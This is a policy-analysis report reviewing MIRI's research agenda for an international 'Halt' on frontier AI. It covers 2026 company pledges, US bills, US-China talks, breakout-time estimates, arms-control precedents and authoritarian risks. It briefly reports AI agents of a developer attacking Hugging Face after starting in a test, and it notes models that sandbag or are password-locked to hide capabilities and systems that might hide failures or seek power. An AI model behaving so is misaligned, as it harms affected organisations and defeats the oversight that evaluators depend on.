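On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. WLRN reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with his call for a slower pace.

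Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators regardless of what its competitors did, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators could make it harder for a company to hide a dangerous incident, but their presence doesn't slow AI development. Coordinating the pace of development would slow it, if the companies could agree on a pace and check that the others were keeping to it. Neither measure is a Halt, and Amodei rejected a pause in his November follow-up.

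Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, then signed a White House accord on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. A company could start its largest ever training run without breaking any of these promises.

### What Congress could do

Two bills would go further and let the US government stop a company. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would allow the commerce secretary to suspend or restrict AI development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require large developers to be able to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Both would provide parts of the domestic off switch that Barnett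 and Scher ask about.

According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the second bill would cover a system that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, if the company offering it had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident and would pay up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

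Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, but the bill probably wouldn't have covered that attack. It applies to systems that companies offer to others, whereas the attack involved a model OpenAI hadn't released. It also excludes incidents inside structured tests, and the attack began in one. The revenue test also appears to exempt a new model for at least part of its first year, when nobody yet knows how it behaves. The bill was still in committee on 26 November.

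Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced plans for something closer to MIRI's goal, a ban on developing and deploying superintelligence. Unlike a Halt, though, the ban is meant to be permanent, and as American law it wouldn't bind Chinese companies.

The November elections improved the prospects for AI legislation. According to Wiblin, the Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House from January 2027. He thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the result. The Tribune's *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses* attributes the victory mainly to anger over the cost of living and the war with Iran, so it would be wrong to treat the victory as a vote for a halt.

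| What supporters want to do | Votes they need | Republican votes they need if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Get a bill past a Senate filibuster | 60 in the Senate | 4 |
| Override a presidential veto | 67 in the Senate and 290 in the House | 11 and 40 |
| Ratify a treaty | 67 in the Senate | 11 |

Wiblin thinks the 60 votes are probably within reach, but that at today's level of concern, overriding a veto would require watering down the rules. Trump reminded reporters of his veto the day after the election, and he will be in office until January 2029. Analysts still expected strong AI spending in 2027 (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*), so they evidently weren't planning for a halt.

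Congress could attach some measures to bills that a president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the annual defence bill. It could also make company staff testify under oath. Wiblin would ask them which models they are training now, how much compute they are using, and whether they have withheld embarrassing test results. The answers would help anyone trying to decide when a Halt was necessary. But Congress can't negotiate an agreement with China, so even a large majority couldn't create an international off switch against the president's wishes.

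### Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, though US officials had announced plans for an incident line. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits.

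The channel could be valuable if American AI agents broke into a Chinese power station, or the reverse, because one government could tell the other that it hadn't ordered the attack. But it would have to know this first. In July, OpenAI took a week after an attack ended to connect it to its own agents, so an American official who answered the phone on the first day could only have said that he didn't know. The investor Stephen Wu has asked what will count as an incident and who will staff each end of the channel.

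Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. They agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. They also promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders at a meeting on 19 November that the United States opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

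Governments can set up crisis channels long before they limit weapons. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline. They didn't limit their numbers of long-range missiles until 1972.

The table compares what came out of 2026 with MIRI's draft agreement.

| Measure | What it restricts | Who can end it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
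| Company pauses | Some of the company's own work | The company | The company |
| White House accord | No particular training run | Any company that signed | An external auditor |
| US-China incident channel | Nothing | Either government | Nobody |
| AI Kill Switch Act, if Congress passes it | Some large commercial systems, after an incident | Congress, by repealing it | The Department of Homeland Security |
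| MIRI's draft agreement | Large training runs, unregistered chips and some research | The United States and China together, or any country by withdrawing for itself | Inspectors and intelligence agencies |

Nothing that governments or companies adopted in 2026 would let one country establish that AI development had stopped in another.

### Would restraint do more harm than good?

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, gives one of the more careful accounts of the drawbacks of restraint. He says humanity needs progress on safety, good evaluation of risk, and *capability restraint*, the ability to slow or stop AI development when safety requires it.

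Carlsmith's basic argument is that safety work takes time. If a developer needs two years to make the next generation of AI safe and a rival will build that generation in one, the safety work will finish too late, even if the problem was solvable. AI systems may speed up the work, but they will need time as well. Carlsmith says that people who accept that such situations are realistic and still oppose restraint are in effect planning to die in them. He therefore considers the case for at least "building the brakes" quite strong. His argument is close to MIRI's case for an Off Switch.

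Carlsmith takes seriously the objections that brakes might not work or might cause other disasters. He calls stopping progress "red-lighting" and approving further steps "green-lighting". Green-lighting is harder to organise between rivals, because officials can't easily judge whether a new model is safe without seeing how it works. MIRI's draft has this problem even for medium-sized training runs, which need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Governments could postpone green-lighting, but Carlsmith warns that they might not have long to do so if red-lighting worked badly.

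He is also concerned about an *overhang*, progress that builds up during a pause and that developers could exploit all at once when it ended. Suppose governments stopped large training runs for two years, but the world's AI compute grew tenfold and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to one-ninth. The first developer to resume could then train as if it had 90 times as much compute. The research restrictions in MIRI's draft would reduce the gain from better methods, but the growth in compute could remain unless the Council capped chip production. A pause that collapsed after two years might therefore leave the world worse prepared than a steady slowdown.

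Carlsmith also worries that a badly planned effort could cause a political backlash without improving safety, and that an agreement could concentrate power or give ground to authoritarian states. These are stronger arguments against a hasty or one-sided halt than against preparing for one. If an Off Switch took years to design, governments would at least have time to find such mistakes.

### Will there ever be a treaty?

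Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who founded Gladstone AI, have interviewed leading arms control negotiators and concluded that the United States and China won't sign an AI treaty if things continue as they are. Jeremie Harris told Shapira that a treaty was a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. He also said the technology to confirm that China had stopped doesn't exist yet. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told AFP that any AI arms control treaty was very unlikely "for the foreseeable future".

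A president might be able to commit the US to a halt without the Senate's approval, since presidents often make agreements with other countries without submitting them as treaties. Trump and Xi arranged their incident channel this way. But a later president can usually leave such an agreement more easily than a treaty, which is a serious drawback for a moratorium that might have to last for decades.

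The more serious objection is that verification technology is probably a few years away, while an emergency might leave governments a few weeks to act. A Halt that began before the technology was ready would have to rely on switching off whatever inspectors couldn't check.

The Harrises don't rule out all agreements. They expect an AI accident with a large death toll to send Trump into direct talks with Xi about a slowdown, and they want the United States to have enforcement tools ready by then. In practice, this is similar to what MIRI recommends. Their main disagreement with MIRI is about whether countries can be persuaded before people die. The muted official response to the Hugging Face attack, in which nobody died, supports the Harrises, but one incident can't settle the question. A deadly accident could instead make each government blame the other and race harder.

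### The administration's case against slowing down

Trump's objection is partly about motives. In September he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy. Companies that ask for rules may hope to burden smaller competitors, so it is fair to be suspicious of them. But that motive wouldn't explain why independent researchers had been asking for stricter rules for years, or why MIRI wants measures that would stop the leading companies from doing their main work.

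The administration's second argument, made by Bessent, is that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A lead would help against a hostile government with weaker AI, but it would do little against an American company's own agents, like those that attacked Hugging Face. A Halt that bound both countries would also not require the United States to fall behind, though the administration would have to believe that China was complying.

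Chan thinks confidence in the American lead in AI gives Trump more freedom to approve talks with China, which might make an agreement easier. But a president who believes he is winning has less reason to stop, and Trump has so far used the lead to justify going faster.

Some members of Congress object more mildly that they don't understand the technology well enough to write good laws about it. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI legislation can't be rushed. Kennedy replied that another study could cause further delay. Both sides have a point, and an Off Switch would partly address both concerns, because governments could start counting chips and planning for emergencies while the study went on.

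### Getting ready for the next shock

Wiblin guesses that only an event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack will change Trump's mind or produce a majority that can override him. He suggests the event might be an AI showing a long-term interest in gaining power, an attack that interrupts services ordinary people use, or at worst a pandemic. Since politicians might within days become 10 or 100 times more willing to act, he wants people to draft good legislation now.

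Wiblin expects the politics to be very different by then. Current bills try to disturb AI companies as little as possible, but angry voters might want the government to interfere with them. Most of the legislators involved would be new to the subject and would need a message simple enough to explain to everyone. He thinks that message will be "ban superintelligence".

That slogan is easy to understand but hard to turn into a law. MIRI's draft international agreement proposes limits that officials could enforce, but it would take months to negotiate and put into effect. In the first days of an emergency, the US government would rely on its existing powers, and nobody at MIRI has yet worked out how far those go.

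## What would keep a halt stable for years or decades?

A Halt could start well and still collapse a few years later because a government cheats, quits, or comes to suspect that somebody else is cheating. Barnett and Scher discuss this danger using a term from nuclear arms control, *breakout time*, which is how long a country would need to complete a forbidden project once it started in earnest. The Halt can withstand cheating only if

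time to detect + time to decide + time to respond < breakout time.

Governments can make a Halt more stable by noticing violations sooner, agreeing in advance how to respond, or slowing forbidden projects.

### How long would a violation take?

Suppose a government has hidden 10,000 chips, each of which can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and reaches 40% of that speed in practice. Suppose also that a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations to train, though nobody knows the true figure. The training run would take

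10²⁶ / (10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 290 days. Under the faster assumptions in MIRI's draft agreement (an 8-bit number format and 50% utilisation), it would take 116 days.

The same chips could pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations within three days, before any government could stop them. This is tolerable under the draft because the limit is meant to be well below the dangerous level, but governments would still have to stop a run before it produced a dangerous model.

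| Hidden chips | Time to train with today's methods | With methods 3 times as efficient | With methods 10 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 10 days | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 96 days | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 2.6 years | 290 days |
| 100 | 79 years | 26 years | 8 years |

A cheater with a tenth as many chips needs ten times as long to train the same model, but more efficient training methods can make up the difference. At the historical rate of improvement, threefold a year, that would take about two years. Barnett and Scher think progress might be slower for secret projects, since ideas may get harder to find, and years of private research may leave public knowledge far behind the best methods.

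These times assume that the chips are already installed and running. A government that had to build a data centre first would need longer, though perhaps not much longer. Elon Musk's company xAI says it built its first 100,000-chip site, in Memphis, in 122 days. xAI built openly and used ordinary suppliers, so a secret project under a Halt would presumably be slower. MIRI estimates that if governments dismantled the existing chips and chip factories, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild them. But construction gives a warning only if somebody notices it, and if a government had secretly finished a site before the Halt, construction would add nothing to its breakout time.

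Detection takes time as well. If other governments have a 10% chance each month of noticing the 10,000-chip project, it has a 37% chance of finishing its 290-day run unnoticed. To be 95% sure of finding it within six months, they would need a 39% chance of noticing it each month.

Inspectors can do much less about a government that breaks the agreement openly, using chips it has already registered. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took roughly 12 to 18 million chip-days to train, if its chips were comparable to H100s. A country with a million such chips could use that much compute in 12 to 18 days, and ten times as much in four to six months. Everyone would know at once but would have very little time to respond.

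The draft has a few ways to make this kind of breakout take longer. The Executive Council could cap chip production so that countries can't stockpile chips and then leave. The Coalition Technical Body could require slow connections between chips, which an owner would have to replace before a large training run. If engineers can build reliable controls into chips, the Council might be able to disable the chips remotely. Until then, the United States and China would each have to accept that the other is a few months from a model well beyond today's best.

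### Who stops first?

Barnett and Scher leave open whether the United States should pause first, pause at the same time as everyone else, or make other countries stop before it does.

A pause in one country is the easiest to arrange because it needs no agreement with a rival. Its length depends on that country's lead, which Scher and colleagues put at about six months for the United States. They don't know how long it would then take anyone to get from the American frontier to superintelligence. Six months might be enough for negotiations to begin, but most researchers think verification technology needs a few years.

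*America First*, a Substack article about the autumn's proposals to slow AI down, asks whether the United States could set the pace of AI development alone. It says that no other country can produce a frontier model, and that the need for global coordination rests on the fear that China would otherwise overtake. The article could be right if Chinese developers progress mainly by learning from American models, because an American pause would then slow them too. Barnett and Scher list China's dependence on Western research and infrastructure among the things nobody has measured well.

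The lead is also hard to measure. A developer might deliberately make its model do badly on tests, or "password-lock" it so that it performs well only when a prompt contains a secret phrase. An American president could pause for too long after overestimating the lead, or might never pause after underestimating it. Some ways to extend the lead, such as subsidising American AI companies, would also speed up the development that a pause is meant to stop.

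Making other countries stop first would protect the American lead, but they would have to trust the United States to stop afterwards. The Baruch Plan of 1946 failed over a similar problem. The United States offered to give up its atomic bombs once an international authority controlled nuclear technology everywhere, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. China would probably also reject a demand that it halt while American companies carried on.

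A simultaneous halt avoids this unfairness but requires some verification from the first day. Governments could begin with what they can already check. The draft's commentary suggests registering data centres with more than 100,000 chips in the first ten days, those with more than 10,000 in the next thirty, and smaller ones later. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 similarly left out underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect. But a phased schedule would give owners of smaller clusters more time to hide them.

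### From a question to an attack

Barnett and Scher ask how responses to a suspected violation should escalate. They suggest following a first alarm with more expensive but more reliable checks, such as reading a data centre's logs or sending inspectors. They would also like governments to set up private channels in advance for calming disputes.

The table gives invented times for each step to show how a response might fit within the 290-day run.

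| Step | Time taken | Days since the run began |
|---|---|---|
| Other governments notice something | 90 days | 90 |
| They ask for an explanation and examine logs | 14 days | 104 |
| Inspectors visit | 30 days | 134 |
| Sanctions take effect | 120 days | 254 |
| Sabotage or a military attack stops the run | 14 days | 268 |

The response succeeds with 22 days to spare. If the cheater's methods were three times as efficient, the run would finish on day 96, while other governments were still waiting for an explanation. Facing this danger, they could skip sanctions and attack early on weaker evidence. A short breakout time therefore makes cheating easier and war more likely.

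Four months is also optimistic for sanctions. Iran endured years of them before it accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and AI chips already installed keep working when their owner loses access to foreign banks.

MIRI's draft includes a process for settling disputes, meant to prevent unnecessary "Protective Actions" by other members. Those actions would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could extend to other ways of disrupting a project. The weak point is that either the United States or China can block an inspection of a suspicious site. The draft models these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. A rule like that would make it much harder for a cheater to block an inspection, though no country has ever requested one of this kind under the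 convention.

International bodies face similar limits in enforcing nuclear agreements. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from five security agreements, including the one that created the IAEA. The agency can inspect facilities and verify that a country is keeping its promises, but it has to leave punishment to governments and the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

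Countries that never joined would normally get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment from members. Members could also stop renting them chips over the internet or giving them access to AI models. The draft also requires members to help with, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to prevent nonmembers from building superintelligence. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no such clause. The annotated draft on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies explains that an AI breakout "cannot be allowed to happen even once", whereas the world has survived the spread of nuclear weapons to several more countries.

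Treaties generally bind only the countries that join them, and the UN Charter forbids attacks except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. If treaty members bombed a nonmember's data centre, they would probably claim self-defence against a threat that had not yet materialised, and many governments would reject that claim.

A country could also withdraw from the agreement. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear bomb three years later. A country that left MIRI's agreement would lose its supply of chips and face the measures against nonmembers, but it would keep the chips and factories on its territory. Scher and colleagues therefore want the Council to consider the risk of withdrawal before it approves a sale of chipmaking equipment.

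These measures might work against a small country but would be much less credible against the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons and a veto in the UN Security Council. Between those two, enforcement would depend largely on each government's ability to restart its own programme or interfere with the other's.

### Could the threat of sabotage be enough?

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues argued in 2025 that great powers already have reason to stop any rival from getting decisively ahead in AI. They could spy on the rival's project, then corrupt a training run through a cyberattack, and finally attack power stations or data centres. A government that expected this response might not try to get ahead. Hendrycks and his colleagues named this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy an attacker even after being hit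 first.

This approach is attractive because it needs little cooperation. No country has to sign a treaty or let foreign officials count its chips. It also gives countries a way to respond to a cheater, which an agreement without credible penalties would lack.

Barnett and Scher doubt that the threat of sabotage would keep a halt stable. For the threat to work, rivals must be able to see what an AI project is doing and damage it. Both are probably possible while frontier training needs many thousands of chips in large buildings, but they might not be if training moved to smaller or better-protected sites. Security at AI companies would also have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for a rival government to see the project and sabotage it. This conflicts with MIRI's aim of protecting models from the most capable states.

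Nuclear deterrence is simpler in that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI progress is gradual and governments may disagree about which training run crosses the line. If China attacked after an American company trained a slightly better model, Washington would see the attack as unprovoked, but waiting for clearer evidence might leave China too late to act. Cyberattacks are also hard to attribute, and a government under attack might retaliate before it knew who was responsible.

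Deterrence by sabotage could slow a race without making it safe, since each country would keep advancing as far as it thought its rivals would allow. Barnett and Scher are therefore interested in how such a standoff might turn into an agreement. They suggest sharing the benefits of AI and promising not to attack, if governments can make those promises credible.

A Halt would make sabotage easier in some ways, because registered chips would be in known places and consolidating small clusters would leave fewer targets. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence (2023)* discusses the general problem, drawing on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Arms control requires transparency, but transparency can expose weaknesses an enemy could exploit. A country might hide some of its chips to protect them from attack, without intending to train anything forbidden, and its rivals would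 have no easy way to tell its intent.

### What do the precedents show?

The agenda cites the Iran nuclear deal as a warning and two other agreements as encouragement. These agreements differ greatly in how much governments could verify.

The 2015 Iran deal is the closest precedent to a Halt in its methods. It limited the number of centrifuges Iran could run and the amount and purity of the uranium it could hold. IAEA inspectors monitored the enrichment plants continuously and tracked uranium and centrifuge parts through the supply chain. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, a dispute procedure was supposed to settle the matter within 24 days. American officials estimated that these limits extended the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to at least a year.

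Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was complying with the nuclear deal, but the United States left in May 2018, less than three years after the deal was reached, because a new president thought it was a bad one. Iran began exceeding the limits a year later. By 2024 American officials put the breakout time at one or two weeks, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

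Verification of the Iran deal worked, but domestic politics in one country ended it. Barnett and Scher say that a Halt would have to withstand political change better than the Iran deal did, and ask how it could. Ratification as a treaty might help, since it would show broader support at the start, but a treaty can have a withdrawal clause too. Over 30 years the United States would hold seven or eight presidential elections. If a Halt had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 55% chance of lasting 30 years. At 10% a year, the chance would be about 4%.

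The deal did have one mechanism that would suit a Halt. Any remaining participant could start a process that restored UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not protect a violator. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025. In MIRI's Council, by contrast, nothing happens unless both members agree.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, while American officials suspected a weapons plant. The cause remained in dispute until Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. An attempt to add verification to the convention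 failed in 2001, when the United States rejected the proposed rules.

Few countries now defend possessing biological weapons, so the Biological Weapons Convention has probably strengthened the taboo against them. But it is an alarming model for stopping superintelligence, because the Soviet Union, one of its most powerful members, cheated for almost two decades and the other members couldn't prove it. They survived because the Soviet Union never used the weapons in a major war. If superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI thinks, the world might not survive a secret project that succeeded in building it.

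The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has been far more successful. Countries report their production and trade of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and every country in the United Nations has joined. The agreement restricted trade with countries that stayed out, much as MIRI's draft would, and a fund helps poorer countries pay for alternatives. Scientists can also measure the chemicals in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after Chinese authorities cracked down.

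Scientists took about six years to report a violation of the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals, even though it left traces in the air worldwide. The delay did little lasting damage because the ozone layer changes slowly and had time to recover. An illegal training run would leave no such trace and could finish in months.

Companies could also replace the banned chemicals with others that did the same job. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* argues that this is the crucial difference, because there is no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The United States still had nuclear weapons when it gave up biological ones. The think tank CNAS (2022) describes a similar finding by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof that states resist giving up weapons that have proved useful or that are the only way to achieve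 something.

A possible counterexample in the draft's commentary is the protocol against blinding laser weapons, which countries agreed to before anyone had used such lasers widely. But armies had many other ways to disable soldiers. Governments that believe AI will decide future wars would give up much more by agreeing to a halt.

Several critics doubt that arms control is the right model. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, and that comparing it to nuclear weapons draws attention away from its economic value and raises false hopes of controlling its spread. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also treats traditional arms control as unsuitable, and proposes alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian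 uses. A RAND report finds useful lessons in earlier ways of governing technology but no perfect match for AI, partly because physical things and ideas need different kinds of control.

MIRI's draft addresses part of this criticism by regulating chips, which inspectors can count, and letting companies keep using existing AI. Existing models might partly substitute for more advanced ones, but not for a country that expected superintelligence to give it lasting military dominance. The Halt would be most stable if governments thought, as MIRI does, that whoever built superintelligence would lose control of it, because then they wouldn't think they were giving up an advantage by not building it.

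### Who controls the chips?

Barnett and Scher say that centralised control of chips during a long moratorium would create a major risk of authoritarian rule. A government that knew where every large cluster was and could switch it off would have power over any company, university or newspaper that depended on AI. It could use safety as a pretext to punish its critics.

The Halt might also do little about AI that already exists. MIRI's draft lets companies and governments keep running current models, and inspectors would look for forbidden training. A regime could therefore use a permitted model to read everybody's messages and still pass every inspection. Moving chips into fewer, monitored buildings, as the Halt requires, might also make it easier for the regime to keep AI away from the opposition.

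Inspections don't have to lead to tyranny. The draft's commentary gives two American examples. Each commercial nuclear power plant has two resident inspectors, and slaughterhouses can't operate without government inspectors present. Those officials have a narrow job and can be challenged in court. Keeping both limits on AI inspectors would be harder, because the danger is less well understood and much of the evidence would be secret.

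The agenda's examples of safeguards include keeping military power balanced between states, requiring several parties to consent before anyone uses a control, and trying to teach AI systems shared values. Requiring both American and Chinese approval would make it difficult for either government to shut down the other's data centres, but it would not protect American or Chinese citizens from their own governments, or protect smaller countries from the two acting together. Teaching AI systems shared values is close to the alignment problem that the Halt is supposed to give researchers time to solve.

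In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (November 2026), the libertarian Cato Institute warned that broad powers to shut down AI models would let the US government censor companies whose models produce content it dislikes. The institute wants a clear threshold for action and says the government should have to justify a shutdown to a judge. As an example of a threshold, it cites an Anthropic draft that defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

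A limit on training compute is even clearer and leaves officials little room to single out a company. But the draft also lets officials decide which research is too dangerous and which medium-sized training runs to approve, and those decisions could easily be arbitrary. Courts in the United States could review them, but judicial review would offer much less protection in China, where the Communist Party controls the courts. An emergency would leave little time for a hearing, so a judge might have to review a shutdown afterwards and order compensation if it was unjustified.

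MIRI replies that superintelligence would concentrate power far more than chip controls would. Even if that is right, a Halt that lasted for decades would still need strong safeguards, because the officials who set it up would be replaced by people who might have very different aims.

### What would members get out of it?

A country is less likely to cheat or leave if it benefits from staying. The draft offers members a supply of chips under supervision, and Scher and colleagues mention security and access to AI infrastructure as further incentives. Reluctant countries could face sanctions.

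Barnett and Scher ask how governments could share the benefits of AI more widely. One option is access over the internet, which lets people use a model without obtaining its weights. They distinguish sharing under a Halt, where countries would take part on more equal terms, from the handouts a dominant United States might offer to placate other countries. They also ask what a country could do if the government that controlled the models broke its promise to share.

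Access over the internet is the form of sharing most exposed to a cutoff, since the provider can end it in a moment. A country with its own supervised data centre would be safer from a cutoff, but it would also have the hardware for a breakout. A compromise might be to host chips in many countries in small pods with slow connections, or eventually to host inference-only chips. Poorer countries would still need electricity and engineers, and richer members might have to help pay for these, as they do through the Montreal Protocol's fund.

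The range of permitted AI will also affect how long people tolerate a Halt. Barnett and Scher suggest that developers might use *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe for a particular use, to get more systems approved. Patients and businesses would press their governments to leave the agreement if the list of permitted systems grew too slowly, but if it grew too quickly, the accumulated exceptions could allow the capabilities the Halt was meant to prevent.

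Pressure for exceptions is a particular danger over decades. A regulator might approve one slightly oversized training run for a national champion, or overlook a poorly conducted test, and then find it awkward to refuse the next request. None of these decisions would trigger the escalation ladder, but together they could shorten the breakout time by years.

### How would it end?

Barnett and Scher would lift the Halt once humanity had justified confidence that advanced AI is safe, but they leave most of the details to the people who will make that decision.

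The draft agreement suggests that before the halt is lifted, alignment researchers should have spent years successfully solving problems and should agree that their methods work on superintelligence. Governments should also have strong protection against misuse and the spread of dangerous models, and they might want to deal with mass unemployment and concentrated power first. A public statement from late 2025, which Scher and colleagues cite, sets a similar standard of broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

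The condition about superintelligence is the hardest to meet, because researchers would have to judge their methods without testing them on a superintelligence. Success with weaker models would be encouraging, but a stronger system might fail in new ways or learn to hide its failures. Barnett and Scher write that the field doesn't yet have even a theoretical plan for solving these problems with confidence. If nobody can say what evidence would be enough, a Halt could continue simply because one Council member objects to ending it, or end because the members have lost patience.

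The work might resume in the single international project that Barnett and Scher suggest, under tight security and close monitoring, while everyone else stayed under the Halt. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* gives a stronger version of this idea, an international monopoly on advanced AI like the one many scholars and officials once favoured for nuclear technology. A monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring than a system in which many countries develop AI under detailed rules, since any large project outside it would be a violation, but countries would give up some sovereignty.

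In a Lawfare article, Goldstein and Salib propose a less sweeping arrangement in which the United States and China would jointly back the world's best AI lab. They argue that an AI race offers the winner huge rewards but could mean annihilation for the loser, so both countries would be better off sharing a lab. This would remove much of the incentive for either country to race the other. The lab would still be dangerous if alignment remained unsolved, and its staff would learn methods they could take home if the partnership broke down.

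Barnett and Scher also ask about other routes to a more capable civilisation, including raising human intelligence, copying the workings of a human brain into a computer, and developing kinds of AI that are easier to make safe. The draft may hinder the last of these, because its research restrictions extend beyond machine learning to other approaches that could lead to superintelligence. Researchers would need an exemption to find out whether one of those approaches was safer.

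The Halt might also end before anyone was ready. The full draft warns that leaders could one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project succeeds against the risk of cancelling the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. The choice would be especially bad if detection had become unreliable, because a government that only suspected cheating might decide it had to race, and its rivals would see it racing.

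## Which other groups have worked on these questions, and did the agenda prompt them?

Barnett and Scher expected their team to make progress on only a small subset of their 400 questions and invited other researchers to work on the rest. Many groups have published relevant work since May 2025, but there is little sign that the agenda prompted it. Some had started before the agenda came out, and others were reacting to events in 2026.

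### Who cites the agenda?

A limited search found one paper from outside MIRI that cites the agenda, *The Loss of Control Playbook* by Apollo Research. There are probably more, because the search consisted of five queries in a preprint collection and two on the web, and didn't use citation counts from Google Scholar or Semantic Scholar. The citation shows that Apollo Research knew of the agenda, but not that the agenda prompted the paper. Apollo Research tests AI models for dangerous behaviour and had its own reasons to study loss of control.

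MIRI's later work, including the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, also cites the agenda. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) doesn't cite the agenda, but it builds on papers by RAND and Apollo Research, and some of the agenda's ideas may have reached it through them.

### Which questions were already there?

Barnett and Scher say the works most similar to their own are *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* by Anka Reuel and colleagues and *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* by Sammy Martin and colleagues, both from 2024.

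Reuel and colleagues sort technical problems by what a government might want to regulate (data, compute, models or their deployment) and by what it would need to do, such as verify a claim or secure a system. Their list already includes several of MIRI's chip questions, including how to confirm where a chip is, check what it is computing and protect it from tampering. But the list is meant to support many kinds of regulation, not a halt in particular.

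Martin and colleagues compare whole strategies, including a global moratorium. Another of the strategies, in which one side seeks a strategic advantage through AI, resembles MIRI's US National Project. LawAI's literature review *Advanced AI governance* is broader still, covering topics from the technical characteristics of AI to policy proposals.

By 2025, others had already described a moratorium and many of the tools for checking chips. Barnett and Scher's main addition was to ask what each tool would have to do to make a moratorium work. They also added questions that matter mostly to someone planning a halt, such as which parts of the off switch take longest to build and how a halt could survive a change of president.

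The sources that Barnett and Scher cite under their seven starred questions on the Off Switch and the Halt give a rough idea of how much earlier work they could build on.

| Starred question | Works cited there | Examples of outside work since May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Which chips to monitor | More than 12 | Epoch AI's estimates of algorithmic progress |
| How to monitor known chips | 4 | Studies from RAND and Oxford, tests of power sensors |
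| Emergency response | 3 | RAND's recommendations, Apollo Research's playbook |
| Levers other than compute and security | 3 | Very little |
| Winning support | 2 | Polls and an open letter, but little research |
| Protecting algorithmic secrets | 1 | Security designs aimed mainly at model weights |
| Design of the Off Switch | 0 | Proposals for a "pause button" and for inference-only chips |

The counts are imperfect because Barnett and Scher did not try to cite everything. For example, they don't list *A Narrow Path* under the design question. Still, compute had by far the most earlier work, and much of the later outside work has been on compute too.

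### Similar answers, reached separately

The RAND and Oxford studies of verification both appeared in July 2025, two months after the agenda. RAND's study drew on expert interviews, so its researchers had almost certainly begun before May. Scher co-wrote the Oxford study, so any influence more likely came through him than through the agenda. The design for a processor that enforces rules on AI chips also predates the agenda, since Barnett and Scher cite a 2024 version.

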